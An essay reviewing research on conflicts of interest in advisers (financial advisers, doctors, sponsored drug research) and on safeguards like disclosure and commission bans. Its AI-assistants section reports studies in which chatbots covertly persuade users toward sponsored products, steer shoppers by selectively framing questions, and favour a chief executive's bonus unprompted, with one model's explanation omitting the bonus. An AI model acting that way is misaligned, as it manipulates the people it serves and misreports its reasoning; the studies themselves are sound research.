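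The most important assumption for the division between ends and means is that the adviser knows $x$. An examination won't tell him whether the hiker would be content with flat walks, in which case she might need four sessions instead of twelve. The doctors who badly misjudged what breast cancer patients wanted would have made bad delegates even with no financial interest. Delegation makes most sense when the hiker has already told the adviser her ends and little else in the decision depends on them.

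### How much misalignment is too much?

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when people should let an AI system decide for them, though their mathematics would apply equally well to a doctor. They point out that models like Dessein's assume the person delegating knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In their model, that person is unsure about the agent's values and what it knows.

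To let the agent make *every* decision she might face, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two options once she learned what it believed and wanted. This condition is extremely strict because even one small difference between them would change some possible decision. If the physiotherapist shares all her values except that he cares slightly more about neat gait than about mountains, that difference would decide some choice of treatment.

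Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, because the agent's knowledge may help more than its bias hurts. In one example, Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. If Bob decides for her, he can first rule out one of the wrong amounts. He would get her 2.33 on average if he shared her values. But he is equally likely to value each amount in the box 4 points more or 3 points less than she does, which brings her average down to 1.92. She should therefore open the box herself, though the difference is small.

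Herrmann and colleagues also consider *reach*, which the older models leave out. An agent may have options that the other person lacks. If Alice and Bob have identical values and beliefs but Bob has access to two better boxes, Alice should let him act for her and could even pay him for it. The surgeon's main advantage over the hiker is reach, since the hiker can't operate on her own knee however much she reads. Reach can also make things worse, because some of the agent's extra options may be very bad.

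They suggest that people could learn which agents to trust by delegating repeatedly and keeping track of the results. That would work for booking train tickets, but it is much less help to someone who will have only one knee operation. They also acknowledge that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### Evidence that an adviser can hide but not fake

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists have mostly studied two extremes: cheap talk, in which the adviser can say anything, and verifiable disclosure, in which he can produce evidence or keep quiet but can't lie. The study of verifiable disclosure began with work by Sanford Grossman and with Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

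Suppose every surgeon has an audited success score between 0 and 100, evenly spread, and may choose whether to show it. If none did, the hiker would expect her surgeon to have the average score of 50. Every surgeon above 50 would then want to show his score. Once they had, she would assume that a silent surgeon was between 0 and 50 and guess 25, so those above 25 would show theirs too. The same reasoning applies again at 12.5, and so on, until only the worst surgeon has nothing to gain by showing his score. Economists call this *unravelling*. It doesn't require a disclosure law, because the hiker infers a low score from a surgeon's silence.

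This works only if the hiker knows that the surgeon has a score. Suppose half of all surgeons, good and bad alike, have never had an audit. A silent surgeon may then have a bad score or none at all. The unravelling stops at about 41, because a surgeon with a lower score does better to stay silent and be mistaken for an unaudited one. It can also stop if showing the evidence is expensive, or if the hiker never wonders why the surgeon hasn't mentioned his results.

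Most advisers have many pieces of evidence and can choose which to show. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), Milgrom describes a furnace salesman with a chart of one model's total lifetime cost, including fuel. The chart may be accurate, but a sceptical customer should still wonder what is in the charts he didn't show her. She would need to know something about furnaces to guess which comparison he left out.

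In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties, such as rival salesmen, brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a listener may not need competition if she is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant issues and what the parties want, since she can interpret one party's silence correctly. If she lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for some or all of what she lacks when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

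To see why, suppose the surgeon has a trial in which the operation did better and the physiotherapist has one in which exercises did just as well. Any fact that makes an operation look more attractive helps one of them and hurts the other, so one of them always wants her to hear it. She only has to listen to both men and understand what they show her, even if she doesn't know which trials exist.

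However, the surgeon and the physiotherapist share some interests. If many knees like hers recover on their own within six months, neither of them earns anything by telling her. Hearing both sides works only for questions on which their interests conflict, and a patient who has heard them argue over surgery and exercise may not notice that neither mentioned waiting.

Competition can also reduce how much evidence experts collect. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* examines experts who must put effort into research and can then hide what they find. An expert may put in less effort if a rival is also doing research. A decision-maker may therefore do better with one biased expert than with several, even if some of the others have the opposite bias.

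### Several advisers and no evidence

If the advisers can't prove anything, a second opinion may still help. Suppose two physiotherapists both want the hiker to have one session too many. She sees them separately and announces that she will follow the lower number. If one of them truthfully says "six", the other gains nothing by saying "seven", because the hiker will ignore it. Neither wants to say "five", because she would then have too few sessions. Both may as well tell the truth, and she learns exactly how many sessions she needs.

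A listener can't check one expert against another if they speak in turn and want the same answer. If the second hears the first say "seven", he will agree, because he wants seven too. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) shows that when two experts speak in turn and are biased in the same direction, the listener never gains by consulting both. If they are biased in opposite directions, she always gains, but she still doesn't learn everything unless they can rebut each other in further debate.

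Even with separate appointments, the scheme is fragile. Marco Battaglini showed in a 1999 draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when the decision concerns a single number, experts won't be completely honest if there is even a tiny chance that one of them makes an innocent mistake. If one physiotherapist says "six" and the other "nine", the lower number may be the mistake, so the hiker no longer has a good reason to follow it every time. Once she gives some weight to the higher number, each physiotherapist has a reason to exaggerate.

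Battaglini found that a decision-maker can learn more from interested advisers when the decision has more than one dimension. His example is the American Clean Air Act, which the House of Representatives debated in 1977. Environmental groups supplied evidence about health and pollution and said almost nothing about jobs, while the car industry talked mostly about unemployment. Both sides were strongly biased, but together they gave Congress a good deal of information.

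Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, explain the idea with a budget that a policymaker must divide between education, the military and health care. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military, but neither is biased about health. The policymaker uses the right-wing analyst's report to set education spending and the left-wing analyst's report to set military spending, and health gets the rest. The right-wing analyst's report can't change military spending. It only moves money between education and health, and he agrees with the policymaker about how to divide money between those two, so he tells the truth. The left-wing analyst tells the truth for the same reason. In the version published in 2002, Battaglini showed that this method generally works however strong the advisers' biases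 are.

Battaglini's proof lets spending take any value, even a negative one, but Ambrus and Takahashi found that his result can fail when spending is limited, as in a real budget. Suppose the analysts report that 70% of the money should go to the military and 50% to education. At least one of them has lied, and the policymaker can't tell which. To keep both honest, she would need to respond with a budget that neither would have lied to get. She can find one if their biases are small compared with the range of possible budgets. If the biases are large and point in different enough directions, there may be no such budget, and she can't count on learning the whole truth.

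All these schemes also assume that the advisers don't talk to each other. Two physiotherapists who know each other can agree to say "seven". The analysts could also agree to inflate each other's favourite programmes at the expense of health. Akoz and Samsonov (2023) model a group of interested parties who negotiate over what a decision-maker can learn. The hiker can limit the risk by finding her second physiotherapist in another town, but when a government consults an industry, the experts have usually known each other for years.

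### Listeners who take advice literally

So far, the hiker has always known what her adviser wanted and allowed for it. Ottaviani, whose paper was funded by Britain's financial regulator, also considers clients who simply do as they are told. Let $n$ be the share of these naive clients, and suppose the adviser can't tell them from the others. He can then settle into a habit of overstating the best number by

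$$\frac{b}{n}$$

The physiotherapist adds two sessions if half of his patients are naive, but ten if only one in ten is. The sceptical patients know this and subtract the right amount, so he holds back only because he doesn't want to overtreat the naive ones too badly, and he has less reason to hold back when there are fewer of them.

The sceptics benefit greatly, because they can now work out exactly how many visits they need. When every patient was sceptical, they could learn only whether they needed few, some or many. The naive patients are worse off. With $b = 1/20$, the average squared error across all patients is 0.0025 if everyone is naive, 0.005 if half are and 0.025 if one in ten is. Teaching more people to distrust their advisers could therefore increase the total harm, because those who still trust them would do much worse. Ottaviani suspects that this may not hold when there is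 a limit to what an adviser can recommend. For example, a physiotherapist who told someone with a mildly stiff knee to come 30 times would probably lose even his most trusting patients.

Naive clients also explain why anyone would pay to bias an adviser. If every investor knew about a fund company's commissions and discounted the advice accordingly, the company would gain nothing by paying them, and the advice would only become vaguer. But if some investors take the advice at face value, the commissions bring in their money.

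## How often do interested advisers misstate the best means?

To count misstatements, a researcher would need to know which option was best, which one the adviser thought was best and what the adviser told the client. Researchers hardly ever have all three for a large number of advisers, so they look for situations in which most things stay much the same while one changes, such as the client's savings, the doctor's fee, the patient's knowledge or the sponsor of a trial.

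### Financial advisers

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) reports a study in which trained auditors posed as ordinary savers and made nearly 300 visits to financial advisers around Boston in 2008. Each auditor described a fictional set of investments. Some were chasing returns, or buying whatever had recently gone up, which is usually a mistake but earns advisers money because it keeps clients trading. Others held cheap index funds, which follow the market and are a sensible choice but earn advisers very little. A third group had put a lot of money into their employer's shares, which is risky and earns an adviser nothing.

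An adviser who cared only about the client would have left the index funds alone and questioned the other two portfolios. Instead, advisers encouraged the return chasers and pushed actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments for a higher fee, even to auditors who already held cheap, well-diversified index funds. They recommended active funds in about half the visits and index funds in fewer than one in ten.

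This is good evidence that the advice followed the advisers' interests, at least in first meetings in one city. But it doesn't show whether the advisers believed what they said.

One way to find out is to look at how advisers invest their own money. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, obtained records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who kept personal accounts at their firm. Clients couldn't see the advisers' accounts, which held much the same investments as their own. The advisers' funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, against 2.36% for the clients' funds. After fees, both groups earned about 3% a year less than the market would have paid for the same risk, or roughly 1,660 Canadian dollars a year on the average client's account of 55,300 dollars.

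The advisers probably thought the bad funds they bought were good, rather than buying them just to tell clients they owned them too. More than 400 of them stopped advising during the period, and those who kept their accounts went on chasing returns and buying expensive active funds when they no longer had clients to persuade. The average adviser would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying his clients' portfolios exactly, and it is hard to see why he would have invested worse for himself than for his clients if he had known better.

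Some of these advisers did recommend trades that served themselves. In *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier draft, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) looked at funds that charge clients for selling within about seven years. Once that charge expired, advisers moved clients into new funds and collected another commission, typically 5% of the investment. The new fund was almost always of the same style as the old one, so the client gained nothing. These trades explain only a little of the harm, though. Differences in advisers' pay accounted for 0.4% of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Adding the advisers' own return chasing raised the share explained to 11.2%.

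Linnainmaa and his co-authors conclude that the advisers have the wrong beliefs rather than the wrong incentives. The evidence for sincerity is strong, but it doesn't rule out incentives as the source of the beliefs. All these advisers worked on commission, so comparing them with one another can't show what they would have recommended without it. Someone who thinks that people should buy an index fund and forget about it is also unlikely to take a job selling active funds, as the researchers themselves point out. (Canadian financial firms helped to fund the research and had reason to like its conclusion, though probably not the part about expiring sales charges.)

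Models of cheap talk assume that the adviser knows the right answer, so sincere error is a problem for them. If the hiker's physiotherapist believes that knees like hers need 15 sessions when they need six, knowing about his fee won't help her much.

### Doctors

Many American doctors earn more when they provide more care, so researchers can study what happens when fees change. In 1997, Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covers most older Americans, merged its 210 payment areas, which had different fees, into 89. This raised fees in some places and lowered them in others, for reasons unrelated to the health of the people there. For example, Wisconsin's eight areas became one, while neighbouring Minnesota had a single area throughout and could serve as a comparison.

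*Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) followed a random 5% of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. Where fees rose by 2%, doctors provided about 3% more care. Most of the increase came from elective procedures such as cataract surgery and colonoscopy, while dialysis and cancer procedures changed little. Patients with heart disease also got more care. The extra care had no significant effect on their deaths, heart attacks or hospital stays, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

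None of this proves that doctors misled anyone. An eye surgeon who starts operating on Saturdays because the fee has gone up may give the same honest advice as before, and some of the patients may have been waiting for months. But the fee mattered most for treatments that people can reasonably accept or refuse, like the hiker's knee operation, where a slightly slanted description can change the patient's decision.

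Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, come closer to testing the advice itself, because they studied patients who are hard to mislead. American obstetricians typically earn a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. In California and Texas, mothers who were doctors were 7–9% less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers. At California's overall rate of about 33%, that would mean two or three fewer caesareans per 100 births.

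The difference came from operations that followed an attempt at labour, when a woman can't easily get a second opinion. At most a quarter of the difference arose because doctors chose different hospitals or obstetricians. The doctors and their babies also had fewer health problems afterwards.

Doctors may dislike surgery more than other people do, or have more time to recover without it. Johnson and Rehavi could check this because about 15% of births in California are in hospitals owned by a health insurer. The insurer pays nearly all its doctors a salary and bears the cost of any surgery, so it loses money on a caesarean. Mothers who weren't doctors had fewer caesareans in those hospitals than elsewhere, while the rate for mothers who were doctors, after allowing for medical risk, was the same in both. A general dislike of surgery wouldn't produce that pattern.

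But nobody recorded the conversations. An obstetrician may have said the same thing to every mother, and only the mothers who were doctors knew enough to question it. She may also have taken more care over a colleague. The effect is modest, since the great majority of these caesareans would apparently have gone ahead even if every mother had been a doctor.

Estate agents, unlike the Canadian fund advisers, don't seem to follow their own advice. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that agents leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes, and sell them for more. An agent gets only a small share of any extra money a client's house brings in, so he has a reason to recommend the first decent offer.

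### Research that companies pay for

A regulator who wants to know whether a drug works usually reads published trials, many of them funded by the manufacturer. In the 2017 version of a review for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and his colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with independent ones. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 60 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, for example, about 80 out of 100 company-funded ones would.

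Some of this may be innocent, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs that have done well in early tests, and those drugs are more likely to work. But that can't explain why the sponsor's drug usually wins when companies test their drugs against each other. In 2006, the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and his colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the company-funded trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. When olanzapine was tested against risperidone, the winner tended to be the drug whose maker had paid for the trial.

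A company can get results like these without inventing data. It can give patients too little of the rival drug, or so much that they suffer side effects. It can measure the symptoms that its own drug treats best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Lundh and his colleagues found that company-funded trials did about as well as others on the standard checks of quality, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did. A regulator can catch that mismatch by reading beyond the summary, but she can't easily spot a badly chosen dose unless she knows the drugs.

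Outright deception also happens. In 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, three scientists from outside Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. In 2017, lawsuits by people who blamed Roundup for their cancers made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one, a company scientist suggested that Monsanto could save money on a new paper by writing it and having outside experts edit and sign it. He recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way.

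In 2025, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes showed that the review was still one of the most cited papers on glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup. The journal retracted it late that year, 25 years after publishing it and eight years after the emails came out. The editor said Monsanto employees might have written parts of it without being credited. He also said its conclusions about cancer were based entirely on Monsanto's own unpublished studies, although other long-term studies existed. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the paper acknowledged the company's help.

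The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it a probable carcinogen in 2015, but American and European regulators, who had plenty of other evidence, have judged it unlikely to cause cancer. The signatures did harm by making regulators think they had the opinion of three independent experts as well as Monsanto's, when they may mostly have had Monsanto's twice. One case can't show how common ghostwriting is, and this one came to light only because people sued.

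### AI assistants

Researchers can give a chatbot a financial interest by adding a sentence to its instructions, which is easier than giving a surgeon one. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a large Kindle catalogue. They secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse than the others on average. Some people used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot.

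| How people chose | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Putting the sponsored books first in the chat made no significant difference compared with the search page, but instructing the AI models to persuade had a very large effect. Fewer than a quarter of the people in that group noticed any bias, and a warning and a "Sponsored" label hardly reduced the effect. The five models in the experiment were about equally persuasive.

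It is less clear that the chatbot harmed people than that it influenced them. Everyone could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as anyone else. When they learned what had happened, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. Perhaps most of them were as happy with one novel as with another. A patient choosing between an operation and exercises has much more to lose from being steered in this way.

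The experiment shows how well a chatbot can steer people when a company tells it to, but not how often companies give such instructions. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, examined the main providers' public statements about advertising as of May 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft said they put advertisements below the chatbot's answer, and OpenAI added that the advertisements don't influence the answer. Google could also show them within its AI search summaries. Anthropic promised not to show any. Qiu and Mei found no provider that disclosed selling space inside the generated text. These are the companies' own accounts, which outsiders can't easily check.

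An assistant can also steer people without saying anything false or even recommending anything. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li 2026), the sponsor influences only the question that an assistant asks. Suppose one pair of headphones has excellent sound but is uncomfortable, and another is very comfortable but sounds mediocre. Their batteries are equally good. The maker of the comfortable pair pays the assistant, which asks the shopper whether she cares more about comfort or battery life. She cares most about sound, but the question doesn't mention it, so she truthfully answers "comfort". A second AI system that knows nothing about the sponsor then recommends the comfortable pair, because she seems to care most about comfort.

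Li tested 40 cases in which one assistant asked a simulated shopper a question and a second system then picked a product. When the question was neutral, the second system picked the sponsor's product 40% of the time. This rose to 70% when the assistant's instructions were to ask about the strength of the sponsor's product and leave out its rival's. The change made 12 of the 40 shoppers worse off and none better off, according to the preferences Li had given them. But no choices changed when the instructions said only that the platform would benefit from one product and that the assistant should still be helpful.

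The shoppers were artificial and the cases were all built alike, so the percentages don't predict anything about real shops. The example matters because most of the misstatements so far concern means, while this assistant gets the shopper's ends wrong by never asking about the one she cares about most. She also has little chance of noticing, because the recommendation fits what she said. An AI judge found this to be true in all 20 of the conversations it looked at. A surgeon could do the same to the hiker by asking whether she would rather avoid stiffness or a long course of exercises, but never how she would feel about lasting pain.

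Other assistants may favour someone without being instructed to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models to advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending, for example on research. The chief executive would get a \$250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached \$9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to reach the target, and in others it would fall just short unless it made the cut. They told the models to be objective and to consider long-term value, and varied two sentences stating whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

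Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting about eight percentage points more of the budget when the bonus was in danger than when it was safe. For models that reported to the auditor, the increase was about four points. The difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so it is weaker evidence than the paper's summary implies. A follow-up with four of the models was more convincing. They all reported to the chief executive, but in some trials the bonus went to a different executive. Threatening the bonus raised the recommended cut by 12 points when it was the chief executive's and by four when it was the other executive's.

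Three of the eight models showed no significant tendency to protect the chief executive's bonus. In addition, So and Imas chose the models partly because they expected some to respond more than others, and all eight are well behind the best systems of late 2026. The result shows that this kind of bias can arise without anyone asking for it, but not how common it is in the assistants companies use now.

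Ordinary conversations also provide some weak evidence. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, searched ChatGPT's first replies to 279 people who seemed to be asking what to buy, and found no phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". But he works for a company that serves brands, and an assistant could favour a seller in every reply without using them.

### Lying, selective emphasis, self-deception and honest error

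An error is *corrupt* if the adviser doesn't believe his own advice, and *sincere* if he does. An adviser's interests can cause both kinds of error, so a sincere error isn't necessarily due to ignorance. A surgeon who has earned his living from knee operations for 20 years may have come to believe in them more than the evidence justifies. The hiker's surgeon could therefore give her the same bad recommendation in at least four ways.

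| | What the surgeon does | Would he choose the operation for himself? | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Knows that 20% of patients end up in lasting pain, but says 5% | No | Audits that can catch him, and penalties |
| Selective emphasis | Gives the true chance of hiking again and leaves out the pain | Perhaps not | A full list of outcomes, or a rival who gains by supplying the rest |
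| Self-deception | Remembers his successes better than his failures, because he earns money from the operation | Yes | A different way of paying him, and somebody else to count his results |
| Honest error | Relies on an old trial that later research has overturned, and would do so on a salary too | Yes | Better training and newer evidence |

Penalties for lying wouldn't correct self-deception or honest error, since in both cases the surgeon thinks he is telling the truth. Taking away his fee wouldn't correct an honest error either, and it might not correct self-deception quickly. The Canadian advisers kept their expensive funds after they had stopped earning commissions from clients, so if commissions had shaped their beliefs, those beliefs persisted after the commissions ended. Ending commissions might still change who becomes an adviser, but that would take years to affect the advice.

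Most of the field evidence fits more than one row. The trades that followed expiring sales charges look deliberate, because an adviser has to know the expiry date to time the trades so well. The antipsychotic trials look like selective emphasis, though a researcher can easily persuade himself that the dose he picked was fair. The extra caesareans could fit any of the four rows. An obstetrician deciding during a slow labour may sincerely believe that surgery is safer and not notice that she believes this less often when her patient is a doctor.

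With AI, the person who misleads the customer may not be part of the conversation. If a shop tells a chatbot to push certain books, the shop is responsible whether or not the chatbot has any beliefs, and the remedy has to apply to the shop. Responsibility is harder to assign for the models that protected the chief executive's bonus. So and Imas define the bias by what the models wrote and make no claim about intent. In one trial, a model wrote in its working notes that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision, then recommended ending the research programme anyway. Its explanation to the chief executive left out the bonus. In a person that would look like lying or self-deception, but with a model the practical question is whether different training or instructions would stop it.

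The hiker could ask her surgeon what he would do if it were his own knee. If he has told her the truth but left things out, the question may bring them out. It won't help if he is lying, because he will lie again, or if he sincerely believes in the operation, because he will say he would choose it himself.

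## Which safeguards make advisers more trustworthy?

The least demanding safeguard is *disclosure*, which means telling the advised person about the adviser's interests. The surgeon, for example, would have to tell the hiker that he earns a fee for each operation. Disclosure leaves the choice to her and lets him carry on as before, which helps explain why nearly every American reform of conflicts of interest includes it. It could protect her because she can discount his advice, and because he may avoid interests he would be embarrassed to admit. Experiments support the second reason much better than the first.

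### The jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people discount biased advice enough. They paid 147 American students to play one of two roles. Estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars, after seeing it from about three feet away for ten seconds, and earned more the closer they came. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between \$10 and \$30, and sent an estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was too high. Some of the estimators whose advisers wanted a high figure found a note saying so, in large type, under the suggestion. Cain gives the results in a dissertation with the same title:

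| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high estimate, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high estimate, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | \$16.48 | \$20.16 | \$24.16 |
| Average estimate | \$14.21 | \$16.81 | \$18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | \$5.25 | \$5.14 | \$6.69 |
| Estimator's average payoff per jar | \$1.64 | \$1.59 | \$1.25 |

Disclosure led advisers to add another \$4 to their suggestions. Estimators discounted the suggestions by only about \$2.50 more, a difference that could be due to chance. A student looking at a jar doesn't know how greedy her adviser is, so she can't work out exactly how much to subtract, as the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk would.

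Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount his advice may deliberately exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call *moral licensing*. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report good evidence for moral licensing. People judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed his interest. The evidence for deliberate exaggeration is more mixed, because a smaller group of advisers became more restrained after disclosure.

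A flaw in the experiment is that even the advisers with no reason to exaggerate guessed too low. The jars held \$18.16 on average, so exaggerated advice pushed the average estimate towards the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but estimators still earned less because their individual guesses were further from the true values, some too high and others too low.

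The researchers fixed this in a second experiment with real house prices, in which estimators had useful information of their own and kept the same adviser for four rounds. Estimators again earned less when they knew about their adviser's conflict of interest. Sunita Sah later repeated this experiment. Her advisers also gave more biased advice after disclosure, though disclosure had little or no effect on the estimates. Across both experiments, disclosure cost estimators money.

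### Why a warning can make advice harder to refuse

A client who takes the warning seriously may still find it awkward to act on. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A man offered passengers \$5 to fill in a short survey, then let them swap the money for a lottery that paid less than \$5 on average. Only 8% swapped when he made no recommendation, and 20% did when he recommended the lottery. When he added that he would get a bonus if they swapped, they trusted him less, but 42% swapped. They didn't want to suggest that he was dishonest, or to cost him his bonus.

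It is not very foolish to give up a dollar or so to avoid an awkward moment. But in another of Sah's experiments, advisers urged people to choose a prize draw worth less than half as much as the alternative, and 81% followed this advice with disclosure, compared with 52% without it. Sah found that raising the stakes didn't remove the effect, though none of the participants were risking their health.

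Disclosing a bias can also make an adviser seem more expert. Sah and her colleagues studied recordings of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men that they had early prostate cancer. Some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Of their patients, 71% went on to have surgery, compared with 26% of the other patients. The researchers also randomly assigned about 450 men to watch a video of an actor playing a surgeon, with or without the same admission. The men who heard the admission trusted the surgeon's expertise more, and 74% of them chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't hear it. Because this difference was much smaller, most of the gap in the real consultations probably had another cause.

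Small changes in how people learn about a conflict of interest, and in when they decide, can reduce the pressure to follow the adviser. When someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict, the share of people who followed the bad advice fell from 84% to 52%. When people could change their minds after the adviser had left, the share fell from 88% to 50%. So the hiker would do better to learn about the surgeon's fee from a hospital letter and make her decision at home.

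The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, tried such a letter with about 1,900 patients, naming doctors with financial ties of \$20,000 or more to industry. After their appointments, 57% of the patients due to get the letter knew about the tie. But they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did, and kept as many appointments. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had changed their opinion of the doctor. Perhaps their trust was justified, but patients who are ill and would have to find another specialist have good reason to avoid thinking hard about their doctor's financial ties.

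In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) warn against relying on laboratory studies in which disclosure works well. They think these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A patient has much less evidence of bias if her doctor sincerely believes in the treatment that pays him best.

### When disclosure helps

The advisers with the coin jars could not choose how they were paid, but those in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) could. Each client saw a small corner of a large grid and had to estimate how many dots in the whole grid were filled in. The adviser, who knew the answer, could choose to earn \$5 if the client was accurate or \$10 if the client guessed at least 100 too many. When the choice was secret, 63% of advisers chose the \$10 deal, which created a conflict of interest. When the client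 would be told, only 33% did. Clients came within ten dots of the right number 35% of the time with disclosure and 14% without it.

How advisers see their job also matters. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosing a conflict of interest reduces advisers' bias if they think their profession puts clients first, and increases it if they think everyone looks after their own interests.

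The hiker's surgeon can't easily avoid being paid for operations, but he can turn down consulting work from a company that makes artificial knees. A disclosure rule is therefore more useful for consulting money than for surgical fees, provided he knows about the rule before he signs a consulting contract.

### Banning commissions

A government can go further and remove the adviser's financial interest in what the client buys. Britain banned fund companies from paying commission to investment advisers at the end of 2012, and the Netherlands did so at about the same time. Advisers in both countries now have to charge clients for advice.

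In Britain, the ban seems to have changed what advisers recommend. According to *Early indications that reforms of financial advice are working*, published in 2014 by the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), advisers sold fewer of the products that had paid high commissions and more of those that had paid little or nothing. Products became cheaper, though advisers' own charges apparently did not. The ban may not be the only cause of these changes, because the same reform required advisers to get better qualifications, as the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) explains.

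Hanzo van Beusekom, a board member of the Dutch regulator, defended his country's commission ban in a speech at the European Parliament. He said the Netherlands had first tried milder measures, such as more transparency, and found them ineffective. An ordinary share fund there cost 0.57% a year, compared with an average of 1.47% in the European Union. But he also said the average commission was 0.7% a year, which would account for most of that gap. Dutch savers who want advice now pay for it separately, so they save much less than the comparison suggests, while those who don't want advice no longer pay for it.

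Researchers disagree about whether bans on commissions make households richer. Sebastian, Noth and Grafe (2023) found that households in developed countries with a ban earned between 1.5 and 2 percentage points a year more on their wealth than households elsewhere. BVI (2023), the trade association of German fund companies, found no significant gain. BVI's members pay commissions, so its result should be read with some caution, but the larger estimate is hard to attribute to the ban alone. If a commission of 0.7% makes up 45% of a saver's costs, as van Beusekom said, abolishing every cost would add only about 1.6 points a year. Countries with bans probably differ from the others in many ways, including how much of their money people keep in shares.

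The main drawback is that people with modest savings may get no advice. A £1,000 fee for a financial plan would take less than 1% of £150,000 in savings, but 10% of £10,000. *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets*, a study by the German think tank cep, concludes that advice seems to have become harder to get in both countries, especially for less wealthy people. A British working party reached a similar conclusion in *Please advise me* (2025).

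The evidence for this complaint is mixed. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) reported that 4.1 million British adults had received financial advice in the past year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. The average client had more than £150,000 under advice. 54% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal help, but the most common reason people gave for not seeking full advice was that they didn't think they needed it.

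Dutch industry reports also describe a fall in the number of households asking for advice, according to Spickers and Jochem's *Consequences of a ban on commission based financial advice*. *The Intermediary Market in the Netherlands 2025*, from the advisers' trade body Adfiz, still counts 5,602 advisory firms serving about 6.3 million households, but that total covers far more than investment advice.

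Van Beusekom thinks no advice is better than bad advice. That is true for someone who would otherwise buy an index fund, but less clear for someone who would leave her savings in the bank. In an illustration from the FCA's research, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same amount invested grew to £21,905. A saver who invested through advisers like the Canadian ones, who cost their clients about 3% a year, would still have ended up with about £16,500. Shares did unusually well in that decade, so a ban that leaves savers in cash won't always cost them as much. The FCA has since drawn up rules for "targeted support", due to start in April 2026, which let firms make suggestions to groups of similar customers without giving each one full advice.

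Banning commissions can also replace one conflict of interest with another. In 2012, Switzerland's highest court stopped banks from keeping commissions on portfolios they manage for clients. *Financial advisors' conflicts of interest may merely be shifted*, by Schaub and Straumann, studies more than 20,000 Swiss portfolios and warns that banks may find other ways to profit at the client's expense. For example, a bank that can't keep another company's commission can still earn more by selling its own funds. Similarly, if the hiker's surgeon worked on a salary for an insurer that paid for operations, he might recommend too few instead of too many.

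### A duty of loyalty

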